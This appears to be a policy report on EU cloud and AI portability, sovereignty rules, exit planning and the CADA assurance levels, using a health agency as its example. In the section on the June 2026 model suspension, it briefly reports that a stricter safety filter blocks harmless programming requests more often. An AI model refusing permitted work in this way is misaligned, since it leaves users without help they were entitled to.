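Early termination penalties could be much larger. If the agency pays €100,000 a month under a three-year contract and leaves halfway through, a penalty of half the remaining fees would be €900,000. The law does not define what counts as a proportionate penalty. It is also unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have its data transferred, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

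Services that a provider built mostly for one customer, and does not sell widely, are exempt from the ban on charges and from the duty to help achieve functional equivalence. The provider must tell the customer about these exemptions before the customer signs. An agency that asks for many special features may therefore make its system harder and more expensive to leave.

### Enforcement and proposed changes in 2026

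National regulators enforce the Data Act. Germany's enforcement law took effect on 30 May 2026 and made the Federal Network Agency responsible. In the Netherlands, ACM published draft guidance on 19 October, with a checklist of 28 questions about contracts. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that old contracts must meet the rules as well as new ones. If a service clearly meets all but one part of the legal definition, ACM would interpret the doubtful part broadly. The guidance is provisional and does not bind the courts.

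The EU may soon narrow the switching rules for old contracts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed exempting services largely adapted to one customer, and services from smaller providers, from most switching duties if the customer signed by 12 September 2025. The ban on switching charges would still apply. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, also expressly allowed proportionate early termination penalties. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that draft opinions from two European Parliament committees would delete the exemptions, because large providers might relabel standard products as custom-made and keep customers locked in for years. The exemptions would spare small providers the cost of renegotiating contracts, but a customer with a long contract might have to wait until it expired to switch.

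The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the current rules will still apply when the ban on charges begins.

Amazon and Microsoft face additional duties under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the most powerful digital companies. The Commission designated their cloud services under the Act on 8 December 2026. They have six months to comply with its rules on data portability and on letting customers change the software they use within the cloud, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, notes that the Commission is still investigating separately how well the law suits cloud services.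 It plans to finish by May 2027.

The United States has no general law on cloud switching, but in an April 2025 memorandum the White House told federal agencies to seek data and model portability when they buy AI. Britain has no equivalent of the Data Act, but an inquiry by its competition regulator concluded in July 2025 that fees and technical barriers discourage switching. The inquiry recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

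## Can portability keep a service running when access is cut off?

Under the Data Act, a customer switching providers has months to move and the old provider has to help, but a customer that suddenly loses access may have only minutes and no help. Britain's bank regulator calls this a "stressed exit" and tells banks to plan for both stressed and orderly exits. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It was then 11:21 p.m. in Paris, so a European health agency with a run scheduled for midnight would have had 39 minutes before it needed its model.

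After a cut-off, the agency can no longer export its files or look up how it had set its permissions. Everything it needs to restart the service, including the decryption keys, must already be stored outside the provider's systems. If the only copy of the keys is in the provider's key service, even a complete backup is unreadable.

### Three levels of readiness

Planners measure readiness by recovery time (how long the service is down) and data loss (how much recent work disappears). With a backup, the agency keeps a copy of its data at a second provider and builds the rest of the service there after the cut-off. With a prepared standby, it also keeps a tested copy of its programs, a continuously updated database and machines it can start at once. With live operation, both providers run the service all the time.

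The table gives rough planning figures for the agency, assuming that it pays its main provider €100,000 a month.

| Level | Recovery time | Data lost | Extra monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup at a second provider | Days to weeks | Up to a day | About €8,000 |
| Prepared standby | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | About €20,000 |
| Live operation at both | Seconds to minutes | Little or none | €100,000 or more |

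The backup figure is based on storing the agency's 2 petabytes at €0.004 a gigabyte. The standby adds four accelerators at €2.50 an hour each (€7,300 a month in total) and about €5,000 for the database and servers. Live operation means paying for nearly everything twice and employing people who know both systems.

Even a plain backup can help an organisation recover. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had backups with another provider and in Google's storage, and it recovered, but members could not use their online accounts for about a week. In September 2025 South Korea's government lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files in a fire at one of its data centres because it had no copy elsewhere.

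A standby must be kept up to date. If a programmer fixes the nightly program at the main provider but not on the standby, the agency will restart with the old fault. The standby's size also affects how soon the work is finished. If the agency lost its model at 11:21 p.m. and took two hours to switch, a six-hour run on eight accelerators would finish at about 7:20 a.m. On the four accelerators in the table, the same run would finish at about 1:20 p.m.

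If the service runs live at two providers and both can change the appointments database, they may give the same slot to two patients. The agency can make each change wait for confirmation from the other provider, but this slows the system and stops it when the link between the providers fails. Without that wait, the agency risks losing the last few seconds of changes or having to untangle them. It also still needs a backup, because if a faulty program deletes appointments, the deletion reaches the second provider almost immediately.

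### The June 2026 model suspension

The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. ICLE understates the effect when it writes that the directive cut off every non-US user. Anthropic is the better source on who lost access because it switched the models off.

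On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, after about eighteen and a half days offline. Customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had also lost access, so a contract with all three clouds would not have helped. Anthropic promised to restore access through those clouds "as quickly as possible".

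Having a second model ready would have helped. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer that had already tested its prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 could have kept its service running by changing one setting. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. The suspension is therefore good evidence that a government can remove a model overnight, but weaker evidence of how a removal affects customers who rely on the model.

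When access returned, the model behaved differently because Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter. The filter blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A customer returning after a cut-off should therefore repeat its tests and record which model produced each answer.

### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Khan lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Accounts differ on Microsoft's role. Microsoft said that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but that it never suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to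 heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial concerns the court as a whole, so it is compatible with Khan losing his account and leaves open who closed it.

The court treated the episode as a warning. It moved from Microsoft's products to a German software provider earlier in 2026, according to three staff members cited in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC* (Quell, 2026). It also replaced insurers and financial companies with ones that have no American presence.

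The wider sanctions of 9 October cut the court off from American technology companies, financial services and the dollar, and gave American companies six months to end their business with it, according to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) reproduces a US Treasury licence that allows certain telecommunications and enterprise software transactions with the court, so the court may keep more access to American software than the announcement suggested. The court used the twenty months between the first sanctions and the wider ones to make a planned switch.

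Moving to a European supplier did not end the court's risk. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a Russian trade press report, says that the Dutch cloud and secure email company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court, apparently for fear of American sanctions. If so, the court lost a European supplier to the same pressure that made it leave an American one. The EU could use its "blocking statute" to forbid European companies to comply with the American measures, but it is unclear whether the statute would protect the court itself, which is an international body.

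### Outages and war

Accidents cut customers off more often than governments do. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the system that manages network addresses for Amazon's DynamoDB database disrupted the company's Virginia data centres for nearly 15 hours, causing problems for Signal, Snapchat and several British banks. For much of that time customers could not reliably start new machines in the region, which defeated any recovery plan that depended on doing so.

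Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted Azure Front Door, a service that directs web traffic, for more than eight hours. Many customers could not open the portal they use to manage their systems, and Microsoft temporarily blocked changes to Front Door settings while it made repairs. The control that redirects users to a standby system therefore needs to run outside the provider that may fail.

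Both outages ended within a day. An agency with only a backup would have done better to wait than to spend a week rebuilding its system elsewhere, so its plan should state how long to wait before moving.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian rules kept most state data inside the country. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes how Resolution No. 263 allowed government data and critical databases to move to cloud facilities abroad. Microsoft later reported that an early Russian missile strike had targeted a government data centre.

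Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to carry the data out of Ukraine, and by June 2022 it had helped to move more than 10 petabytes. Sending 10 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line at 80% use would have taken 116 days. Ukraine's data was safer with the foreign companies that other governments regard as a risk to availability. Ukraine's experience also supports settling legal questions in advance. Otherwise, a health agency may discover only during an emergency that its rules forbid keeping a copy abroad.

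### Why two providers can fail together

If a provider is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If a second provider is just as reliable and fails independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The pair is then available 99.9999% of the time, or all but 32 seconds a year. But suppose staff and programs at both providers log in through one identity service, which is available 99.95% of the time. The service now works only when the identity service and at least one provider work:

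0.9995 × 0.999999 = 0.999499, or about 99.95%

That means 4.4 hours of downtime a year, almost all of it from the identity service. The second provider is still useful, because a single provider with the same identity service would be down for about 13 hours. Adding a third would barely reduce downtime further.

The switch can also fail. If one attempt in ten fails and the agency has to wait for the main provider to recover, downtime with two independent providers rises from 32 seconds a year to about 53 minutes. Running an extra drill would probably help more than choosing a more reliable provider.

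These averages are of little use for assessing cut-offs by order. Eighteen and a half days without Fable 5 is as much downtime as a service with 99.9% availability would have in fifty years, and nobody can estimate the yearly chance of such an order from a handful of cases.

The agency can still look for dependencies that its two providers share. In AI, the most obvious is a single closed model, since its developer can withdraw it from every cloud at once. Using two developers helps less if both are subject to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners while the restrictions on Anthropic were in force.

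Two clouds may also use chips from the same maker. A faulty NVIDIA driver could stop the model at both, and if the agency checks NVIDIA's certificates online before each run, an outage of the checking service would also stop it at both. An identity service is easier to work around. The agency can keep a few emergency accounts at the standby provider that do not use its normal directory, store their login devices in a safe, and set an alarm that goes off whenever someone uses one of the accounts.

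In a legal analysis of CADA, Mondaq advises organisations to map which critical functions depend on a single foreign-controlled provider. The map will include only the dependencies people remember to record. Blocking all traffic to the main provider during a test may reveal others, such as a licence check or a password reset that still goes through it.

### Falling back to a weaker model

No developer can switch off the agency's own copy of an open-weight model, but the agency may have to accept weaker results. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap depends heavily on the task. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's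 best model.

Anthropic ran a more recent comparison during the suspension. Kimi K2.7, a model from a Chinese company that publishes most of its models' weights, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the report behind the order, and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The tests covered one narrow task, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the task was ordinary, so they do not show that the two models are equally capable. ICLE maintains that second-best models may be inadequate for defence and intelligence, even though they are good enough for many other uses.

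Sorting patient records is probably one of those other uses. Suppose 300 patients a night are truly urgent, the main model finds 95% of them, and the fallback finds 90%. The fallback would miss 30 a night instead of 15, or 270 more over an 18-night cut-off. Without a list, all 5,400 urgent patients would depend on somebody noticing them. The agency could also set the fallback to flag more patients and ask doctors to review the longer list.

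#### A minimal viable service

CADA would require some providers to plan a switchover to what its annexes call "minimal viable functionality". For the health agency, this could be a morning list of the most urgent patients among the new records. Searches of old letters, the scan archive and management reports could wait.

This makes the task much smaller. The full archive takes 23 days to copy over a 10-gigabit line, but 10,000 new records of 2 megabytes each take about 20 seconds. A 140-gigabyte model fits on four 80-gigabyte accelerators, with memory left over for its working data. The agency would also need the appointments database and a direct connection from each hospital to the standby. It should set up those connections beforehand, because the hospitals normally send their records to the provider, which would no longer be reachable.

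If no accelerators are available, an ordinary program could flag test results outside the normal range, and nurses could read the flagged records. This would be much cruder than the model, but it would run on an office computer.

Doctors need to decide which functions are essential, because a technician may not know that one column in a report contains the phone numbers for urgent calls. The Dutch government also prioritized essential functions when it prepared for the ICC sanctions. Quell reports that officials first looked for ways to keep paying staff and witnesses under protection, and to maintain security at the court's detention facility.

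### Exit plans and drills under DORA

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. It does not cover a health agency, but the agency could copy its approach.

A firm must have an exit plan for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must cover both the supplier's failure and a decline in its service. The firm must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data securely, and test the plan sufficiently. Its contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. Before signing, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on the same supplier elsewhere. Separately, firms must test their continuity plans at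 least once a year, including the switch from main to backup systems.

EU supervisors can inspect the technology companies that matter most to the financial system. In November 2025 they designated the first of these companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

DORA's transition period is unreliable in a political cut-off because it depends on the supplier continuing to provide the service. A bank can hold a supplier to its contract in a price dispute, but a supplier that has received a lawful order to stop will probably obey it. To protect itself from such orders, a bank needs a plan that works without the old supplier's help.

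Banks seldom publish the results of their exit tests. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a related exercise in 2024, before DORA applied, in which 109 banks responded to an imaginary cyberattack that had damaged their core databases. It required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test. The ECB found that the banks had response and recovery plans, but some needed to do more to meet their own recovery targets and to assess how far they depended on outside suppliers.

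In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the wrong database. The company then found that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably. It recovered using a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier.

The agency could start with a simple drill on a quiet afternoon. It blocks staff from the main provider, including the instructions stored there, and asks them to produce the morning list from the standby. The main system runs separately, so no patient is at risk. Staff record how long the list took to produce and compare the list with the normal one. The drill will also show if the only person who knows how to start the standby is on holiday.

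### What a second provider costs in security

A service that can run on either of two providers stays up if one fails, but attackers then have two places to steal its records from. If each provider independently has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, adding the second raises the chance of at least one leak from 1% to 1.99%.

Using two providers also adds administrators whom the agency did not choose, and the agency's own staff must get two sets of permissions right. In 2024 the US National Security Agency warned that using several clouds can lead to mismatched settings and security gaps. A portable system may also be limited to the features that both providers offer. If only one provider has servers that nobody can log in to, an agency that insists on identical arrangements would go without this protection at both.

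The added risk depends greatly on the level of readiness. If the customer holds the keys to a backup, the second provider has no readable records. A standby can also receive encrypted records, with the agency releasing the keys only after two of its own staff approve the switch. This works only if the database copy stays encrypted until then, so staff may need a few extra minutes to open and check it. Live operation is much harder to defend because both providers process readable records every day. Confidential computing would reduce this exposure, but it would not protect against a provider that tampers with its own hardware.

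The agency can avoid being limited to the features both providers share by requiring a result instead of a feature. For example, it could require that no administrator reads patient records undetected, let each provider meet this requirement in its own way, and reject a second provider that cannot. The agency then has to check two designs, which is a good reason to keep the standby small.

Switching to the standby in an emergency also creates security risks. A tired employee may turn off a failing attestation check to get the list out on time, and an attacker could cause an outage at the main provider to push the agency onto a weaker system. The plan should therefore state which checks staff may skip. If the standby cannot pass the essential ones, the nurses' manual list is the safer fallback.

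A developer that keeps its model's weights secret may reasonably choose differently from the agency. Copying encrypted patient files to a second provider adds little risk, but each additional place that runs the model must hold the weights in usable form. If the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and customers can tolerate a day's outage, keeping them in one well-guarded place may be the better choice.

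## Can these measures replace rules on who owns the provider?

CADA would sort cloud services into four assurance levels and, with some exceptions, let public bodies in the EU buy only services that meet one of them. The upper levels combine staff checks, anti-tamper controls and migration plans with rules on ownership and citizenship. Critics argue that the security measures would be enough without those rules.

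### The four assurance levels

Level 1 is the default. National governments would decide which public activities in defence, policing and critical sectors such as health help preserve public order, and assign each one Level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it found inadequate. According to ICLE, the Commission expects about 10% of public-sector uses to need Level 3 or 4. The health agency might therefore stay at Level 1 or 2, unless its government decided that a leak of patient records or a missing morning list would seriously threaten public order.

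The table summarises the main criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed, if the owner cannot reach data or disrupt the service | Banned, except for owners from recognised countries | Banned |
| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Located in the EU; extra screening and EU citizenship if the customer requires them | EU citizens, with a clearance if they handle classified information | As Level 3 |
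| Foreign software | No specific rule | Harmful remote features blocked, security-relevant parts audited | As Level 2 | No foreign control over how it develops |
| Plan to replace foreign software | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity certificate | No | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| First check | By the provider | By an independent auditor | By an independent auditor | By an independent auditor |

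At every level, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its infrastructure there. Customer data must stay there too, although a public body can make exceptions at the first three levels. A provider that wants a higher level must also meet the criteria for the lower ones.

A foreign-owned provider at Level 2 has to show that its owner cannot read customer data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that EU law does not accept. Auditors would look for proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to hand over data or cut off the service.

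From Level 2 upwards, the provider also has to plan for losing its software suppliers. It must name an alternative to each important product, test it and write a switchover plan. If no equivalent exists, it needs something that keeps a minimal service running. These plans would not help the health agency leave the provider. For that, the agency would rely on the Data Act and its own preparations.

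The criteria cover software but explicitly exclude hardware. A Level 4 service could therefore run on American processors and accelerators, as long as the machines were in the EU. But the firmware and drivers for those chips are software, and American companies control their development. On a strict reading, an AI service that used NVIDIA's chips would fail Level 4 because of the chips' drivers.

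### The exception for recognised countries

A foreign-owned provider can reach Level 3 only if the Commission has recognised its owner's country. The European Commission's draft sets six conditions, and the country must meet all of them:

- The EU has found that it protects personal data adequately.
- It has no power over the provider that conflicts with EU limits on government access to non-personal data.
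- It cannot make the provider degrade or stop a service, or enforce sanctions that EU law does not accept.
- It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to EU cloud services.
- It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The provider must then prove the same separation from its owner as at Level 2.

The United States would probably fail to meet the conditions. ICLE points to US surveillance laws under the second condition, sanctions under the third and export controls on AI chips under the fourth. The June order against Anthropic's models would also count against the country. But Britain, Japan and most other allies have sanctions laws too, so a strict Commission might recognise no country at all. ICLE doubts that any major ally could pass.

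A country could also lose its recognition quickly. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two data-protection decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and an appeal against the third is pending. If a recognised country lost its data-protection decision, the Commission would have to repeal, amend or suspend the recognition. ICLE wants a transition period, because without one the law itself could cause a sudden loss of service.

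### A certificate that does not exist yet

The certificates in the table are supposed to come from the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). ENISA published a draft in December 2020, but governments could not agree whether it should include sovereignty requirements. The European Commission says work on the scheme will resume.

Until the EU adopts EUCS, providers would use national certificates where they exist. France's demanding scheme, SecNumCloud, sets technical requirements and limits foreign shareholdings. In a country with no scheme, the provider would have to show that it meets the highest cybersecurity standards under EU law, which does not identify any particular standard. Two services at the same CADA level could therefore have passed very different tests.

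The delay also matters for encryption keys. According to ICLE, the 2020 draft requires that only the customer know the keys to stored data. It allows exceptions for the "substantial" certificate but not for the "high" one. CADA would therefore guarantee customer-held keys only at Level 4, where the provider has no foreign owner, and leave them optional at Level 2, where foreign ownership is allowed. ICLE reasonably finds this hard to justify.

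### Progress in Parliament and Council

CADA was still a proposal in December 2026, and it cannot become law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The European Parliament briefing listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. The Commission had presented the proposal even though its own quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had given the supporting analysis a second negative opinion (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). In November, Parliament presented a report on the proposal (Euronews, *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA*, 2026). MEPs said the law should give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its technology industry compete (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026).

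Even then, public bodies would have time. If the law entered into force in January 2028, governments would have to finish their first risk assessments by January 2029. An agency that had to move would then have up to 12 months to do so. The Commission could meanwhile change the criteria, which it would have to review at least every 18 months.

### The case for replacing ownership rules

ICLE's brief, by the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz, argues that ownership is the wrong test for CADA's upper levels, because a foreign government can put pressure on any company that has staff, customers, bank accounts or suppliers within its reach. Barczentewicz says the better protection is a system in which the provider cannot hand over readable data even if it wants to. The Commission's own impact assessment accepts part of this argument, saying that customer-controlled encryption can limit a foreign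 authority's access "regardless of the provider's jurisdiction".

Barczentewicz also argues that ownership rules could make services less reliable. If only a few European companies qualified for Level 3, critical services would be concentrated among them, and one failure would affect many public bodies at once. CADA already relies on migration plans and blocked remote features to deal with a cut-off. Barczentewicz would keep these measures and drop the ownership test for companies from allied countries. He would still exclude providers controlled by hostile states, so his proposal would replace only part of the ownership rules.

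ITIF made a similar case in April 2024, two years before CADA. It proposed judging a provider by its technical controls, its independent audits and its reports on how many government requests it receives. It also proposed considering whether the provider's home country has independent courts and has signed agreements on cybercrime and government access to data. ITIF finds it contradictory for countries to rely on each other for defence while distrusting each other's cloud companies. It also warns of high costs, citing an estimate that nationality rules in EUCS would reduce the EU's annual output by between $31 billion and $659 billion. The upper figure is 21 times the lower one, so the estimate is a poor guide to the likely cost.

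Google has listed ICLE among the groups it funds, and ITIF has named Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its donors. All three companies would lose access to some public contracts under CADA's upper levels.

### The case for ownership rules

The European Commission argues that certificates can address technical weaknesses but are not suited to dealing with the authority that someone outside the EU may have over the provider. In its impact assessment, the Commission says this legal risk exists however robust the technology is. The American owner of a well-protected service, for example, must still obey American law. An ownership rule is meant to remove the obligation to obey, whereas technical measures are meant to make obedience impossible and must keep working after every update.

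The Commission also has an economic aim. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Reserving public contracts for European companies would give them a dependable income to invest. ICLE calls this the strongest argument for the upper levels but thinks the policy would fail, because Europe is short of advanced chips, electricity connections and investment rather than customers. This is an argument for industrial policy, so it has to be judged by whether European providers improve. It isn't evidence that patient records would be safer with them in the meantime. The Commission has an institutional interest too, since CADA would give it the power to amend the criteria, recognise countries and overrule governments' choices of level.

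ICLE reports that in March 2026 CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers in Europe, urged the Commission to adopt a stricter rule based on who effectively controls a provider. CISPE also used the term "sovereignty washing" for some joint ventures in which a European company runs an American company's cloud software. S3NS, for example, is controlled by the French defence group Thales and sells services based on Google's technology. CISPE has a point, because being European-owned does not give an operator control over the software. But many of CISPE's members compete with these ventures and would win more business if the law excluded the ventures.

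Eurosmart's *Making CADA Deliver* proposes closing Level 3 to every provider under foreign control, including those from recognised countries, so that customers can tell from the level alone whether a provider has a foreign owner. It also proposes requiring private companies in highly critical sectors to use Level 3 or 4 services. Eurosmart calls itself the voice of the European cybersecurity industry, and its members include secure-chip makers and laboratories that test security products. Some of these members would profit from the extra audits and certificates the paper recommends.

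Open Future fears that CADA would change too little. Foreign-owned providers could qualify for Levels 1 and 2, which would cover about 90% of public-sector uses if the Commission's estimate is right. Most public bodies could then keep their current providers, and the law would add a lot of paperwork without building up European alternatives.

### What the legal cases establish

The main American law in the dispute is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored on a server in Ireland. Police normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of files or messages. The law does not require providers to be able to decrypt data, so customer-held encryption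 keys remain lawful and effective.

A local subsidiary does not solve the problem, because an American parent company can have "control" over data that its subsidiary holds in Frankfurt. A European company may also come under the law if it does enough business in the United States. Ownership therefore affects how easily the law reaches a provider, but does not alone determine whether the law applies.

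In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He also said Microsoft resisted requests it considered unfounded.

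This answer, which supporters of ownership rules often cite as an admission, confirms that Microsoft cannot promise to break American law. That was already clear from the law, and an executive of a French provider could not promise to defy a French court either. Carniaux's statement that no such transfer had occurred is useful evidence of how often the problem arises, but outsiders cannot easily check it because American authorities can forbid a company to disclose some requests.

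The Canadian order against OVH is the main evidence against relying on ownership rules. Canada's federal police wanted subscriber data that OVH held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVH has a Canadian subsidiary, but the order was addressed to the French parent. ICLE explains that the Ontario court considered a "virtual presence" in Canada enough for the order to apply. French law forbids companies from giving foreign authorities some kinds of information outside official channels, but the court thought France was unlikely to punish OVH for complying.

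CADA would probably not have prevented this order, because the Canadian police went directly to the parent company. Its criteria separate an EU provider from its foreign subsidiaries, and auditors would check that a subsidiary has no access to EU customers' data and passes foreign requests to the parent. OVH is still in a better position than a Canadian-owned company would be. Its headquarters and most of its senior managers are in France, so it can appeal and, if it loses, still consider refusing. If it refused, it might lose its Canadian business, while a Canadian owner would risk losing the whole company. The appeal may decide how far a "virtual presence" extends, but the case already shows that European ownership gives a provider more room to resist an order, though it doesn't make the provider immune.

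### Six threats to the health agency

How much an ownership rule would add depends on the threat. The table gives a rough judgement for each threat, assuming the agency's provider has good versions of the other measures.

| Threat | Vetting | Anti-tamper controls | Portability | Customer-held keys | What an ownership rule adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rogue employee | Some | Much | – | Much, for stored files | Very little |
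| An order for stored data | – | – | – | Nearly everything, for file contents | Fewer governments that can give the order |
| An order to read data in use | – | Some | – | Limits how much is exposed | A lot |
| A coerced update | – | Some | A way out afterwards | Protects the archive | Little, unless it covers software makers |
| Sanctions | – | Little | Much, if the substitute is out of reach | Lets the agency open its backup elsewhere | Some |
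| A hostile owner | Little | Some | A way out afterwards | Protects the archive | The most |

#### A rogue employee

A dishonest administrator can work for a company of any nationality. Repeated vetting, temporary access and servers that nobody can log in to all reduce the damage such a person can do much more than an ownership rule does.

CADA's citizenship rule adds less protection than it seems to. Because patient records are normally unclassified, a Level 3 provider could give an EU citizen access to the agency's machine after little more than the background check its certificate requires. The agency could request extra screening, because Level 3 includes the Level 2 criteria, but it would have to know to ask. ICLE instead proposes vetting staff to a defined standard, which would also accept clearances from allies.

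The location rule is more useful. From Level 2, all technical support has to start and take place within the EU, which would rule out an arrangement like Microsoft's use of engineers in China. The rule applies equally to French and American providers.

#### An order for stored data

Customer-held keys deal with most of this threat, whichever government gives the order. The agency should use encryption software from someone other than the provider, because a government could order the provider to make its own software copy the keys.

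An ownership rule helps protect the account details that the provider can still read, because it reduces the number of governments that can easily compel the provider to hand them over. The provider's own government can always order it to do so, so the agency is partly choosing which courts to depend on. A French agency will usually prefer French courts, where it can object in its own language and under laws that its own parliament can change.

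#### An order to read data in use

If a government orders the provider to open the server, a vetted technician would probably obey, and confidential computing does not reliably protect the nightly run. Customer-held keys at least limit how much such an order exposes. If the agency sends 10,000 records of 2 megabytes each for one run, the order exposes 20 gigabytes, or 0.001% of the agency's 2-petabyte archive. Over a year of secret access, the total would be 7.3 terabytes, which is under 0.4% of the archive but still 3.65 million records, all of them recent.

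An ownership rule adds a lot here. If a provider has no foreign parent and no staff or business in the country whose government wants the data, that government has nobody it can order to open the server. It would have to bribe someone, break in or ask the provider's own government for help. This is the strongest security argument for the upper levels, and it applies mainly to data that is very sensitive and regularly used. For an archive the agency rarely opens, customer-held keys achieve nearly as much at a lower cost.

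The agency could also avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines. That might be practical for a nightly job that needs eight accelerators, though less so for a service used by every hospital in the country.

#### A coerced update

A government that wants to change the agency's system can pressure the company that writes the software. Ownership of the cloud provider makes little difference if the provider installs whatever that company sends. S3NS, for instance, has a French owner but depends on Google for most of its code.

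CADA deals with this by requiring source code audits and the blocking of remote features at Levels 2 and 3. An audit covers only the version the auditor reads, so if a supplier releases an update every week and an auditor examines the code once a year, about 51 of the 52 versions go unexamined unless the provider checks them itself. Staged installation and independent builds from the source code would protect the agency better than a yearly audit.

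Level 4 also excludes foreign companies that can steer the software's development. This would remove the threat from a foreign supplier, but it would also rule out much of the software that clouds use now. Open-source software partly avoids this trade-off. If a foreign company or foundation steers a project in a harmful direction, a European provider can copy the code and maintain its own version, provided it has enough skilled programmers.

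#### Sanctions

An American company may have to stop serving a customer that the United States has sanctioned. The sanctions would not automatically bind a European-owned provider, so European ownership helps, but it helps less if they threaten anyone who deals with the customer. The Dutch company that reportedly gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court had no American parent ordering it to do so.

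European ownership doesn't help if the US government sanctions the provider, which could then lose its software licences, replacement chips and access to dollar payments. European ownership of the provider also would not have kept Anthropic's models available in June, because the order went to the developer.

Portability is the main protection in all these situations, but only if the agency has a suitable provider to move to. Moving from Amazon to Microsoft would be useless against an American order that bound both. The agency therefore needs to consider ownership when choosing its standby provider, even if it ignores it when choosing its main one. A rule that no single foreign government may control both providers would protect the service at less cost than a ban on foreign owners. The draft already requires governments to consider using several providers when they assess risks, but it does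 not require those providers to come from different countries.

#### A hostile owner

If a front company for a hostile intelligence service buys the agency's provider, it can replace the managers, decide which employees get access and order repairs that give its own people time with the servers. It may keep the vetted staff and work around them. An insider programme cannot protect a company from its owner, because the owner controls the programme.

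Customer-held keys would still protect the archive, and the agency could switch providers once it found out, but everything it processed in the meantime would be at risk. Only an ownership check, made before the contract and again whenever ownership changes, addresses the cause. Barczentewicz accepts this, which is why he wants to keep a control test for hostile states. CADA's test would catch an openly foreign buyer, but not one that used an EU citizen as a figurehead and hid the real source of the money.

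### Allies and adversaries

ICLE would therefore treat providers from allied countries differently from those from adversaries. It argues that every capable state can compel its companies, so a test of legal powers would not separate the two groups. It would instead ask whether a government is likely to use a provider against Europe and whether the provider could resist. An American company can go to court, lobby Congress and speak to the press, which a company that answers to an authoritarian security service usually cannot do. ICLE would let the Commission decide openly, as a political matter, which countries to trust.

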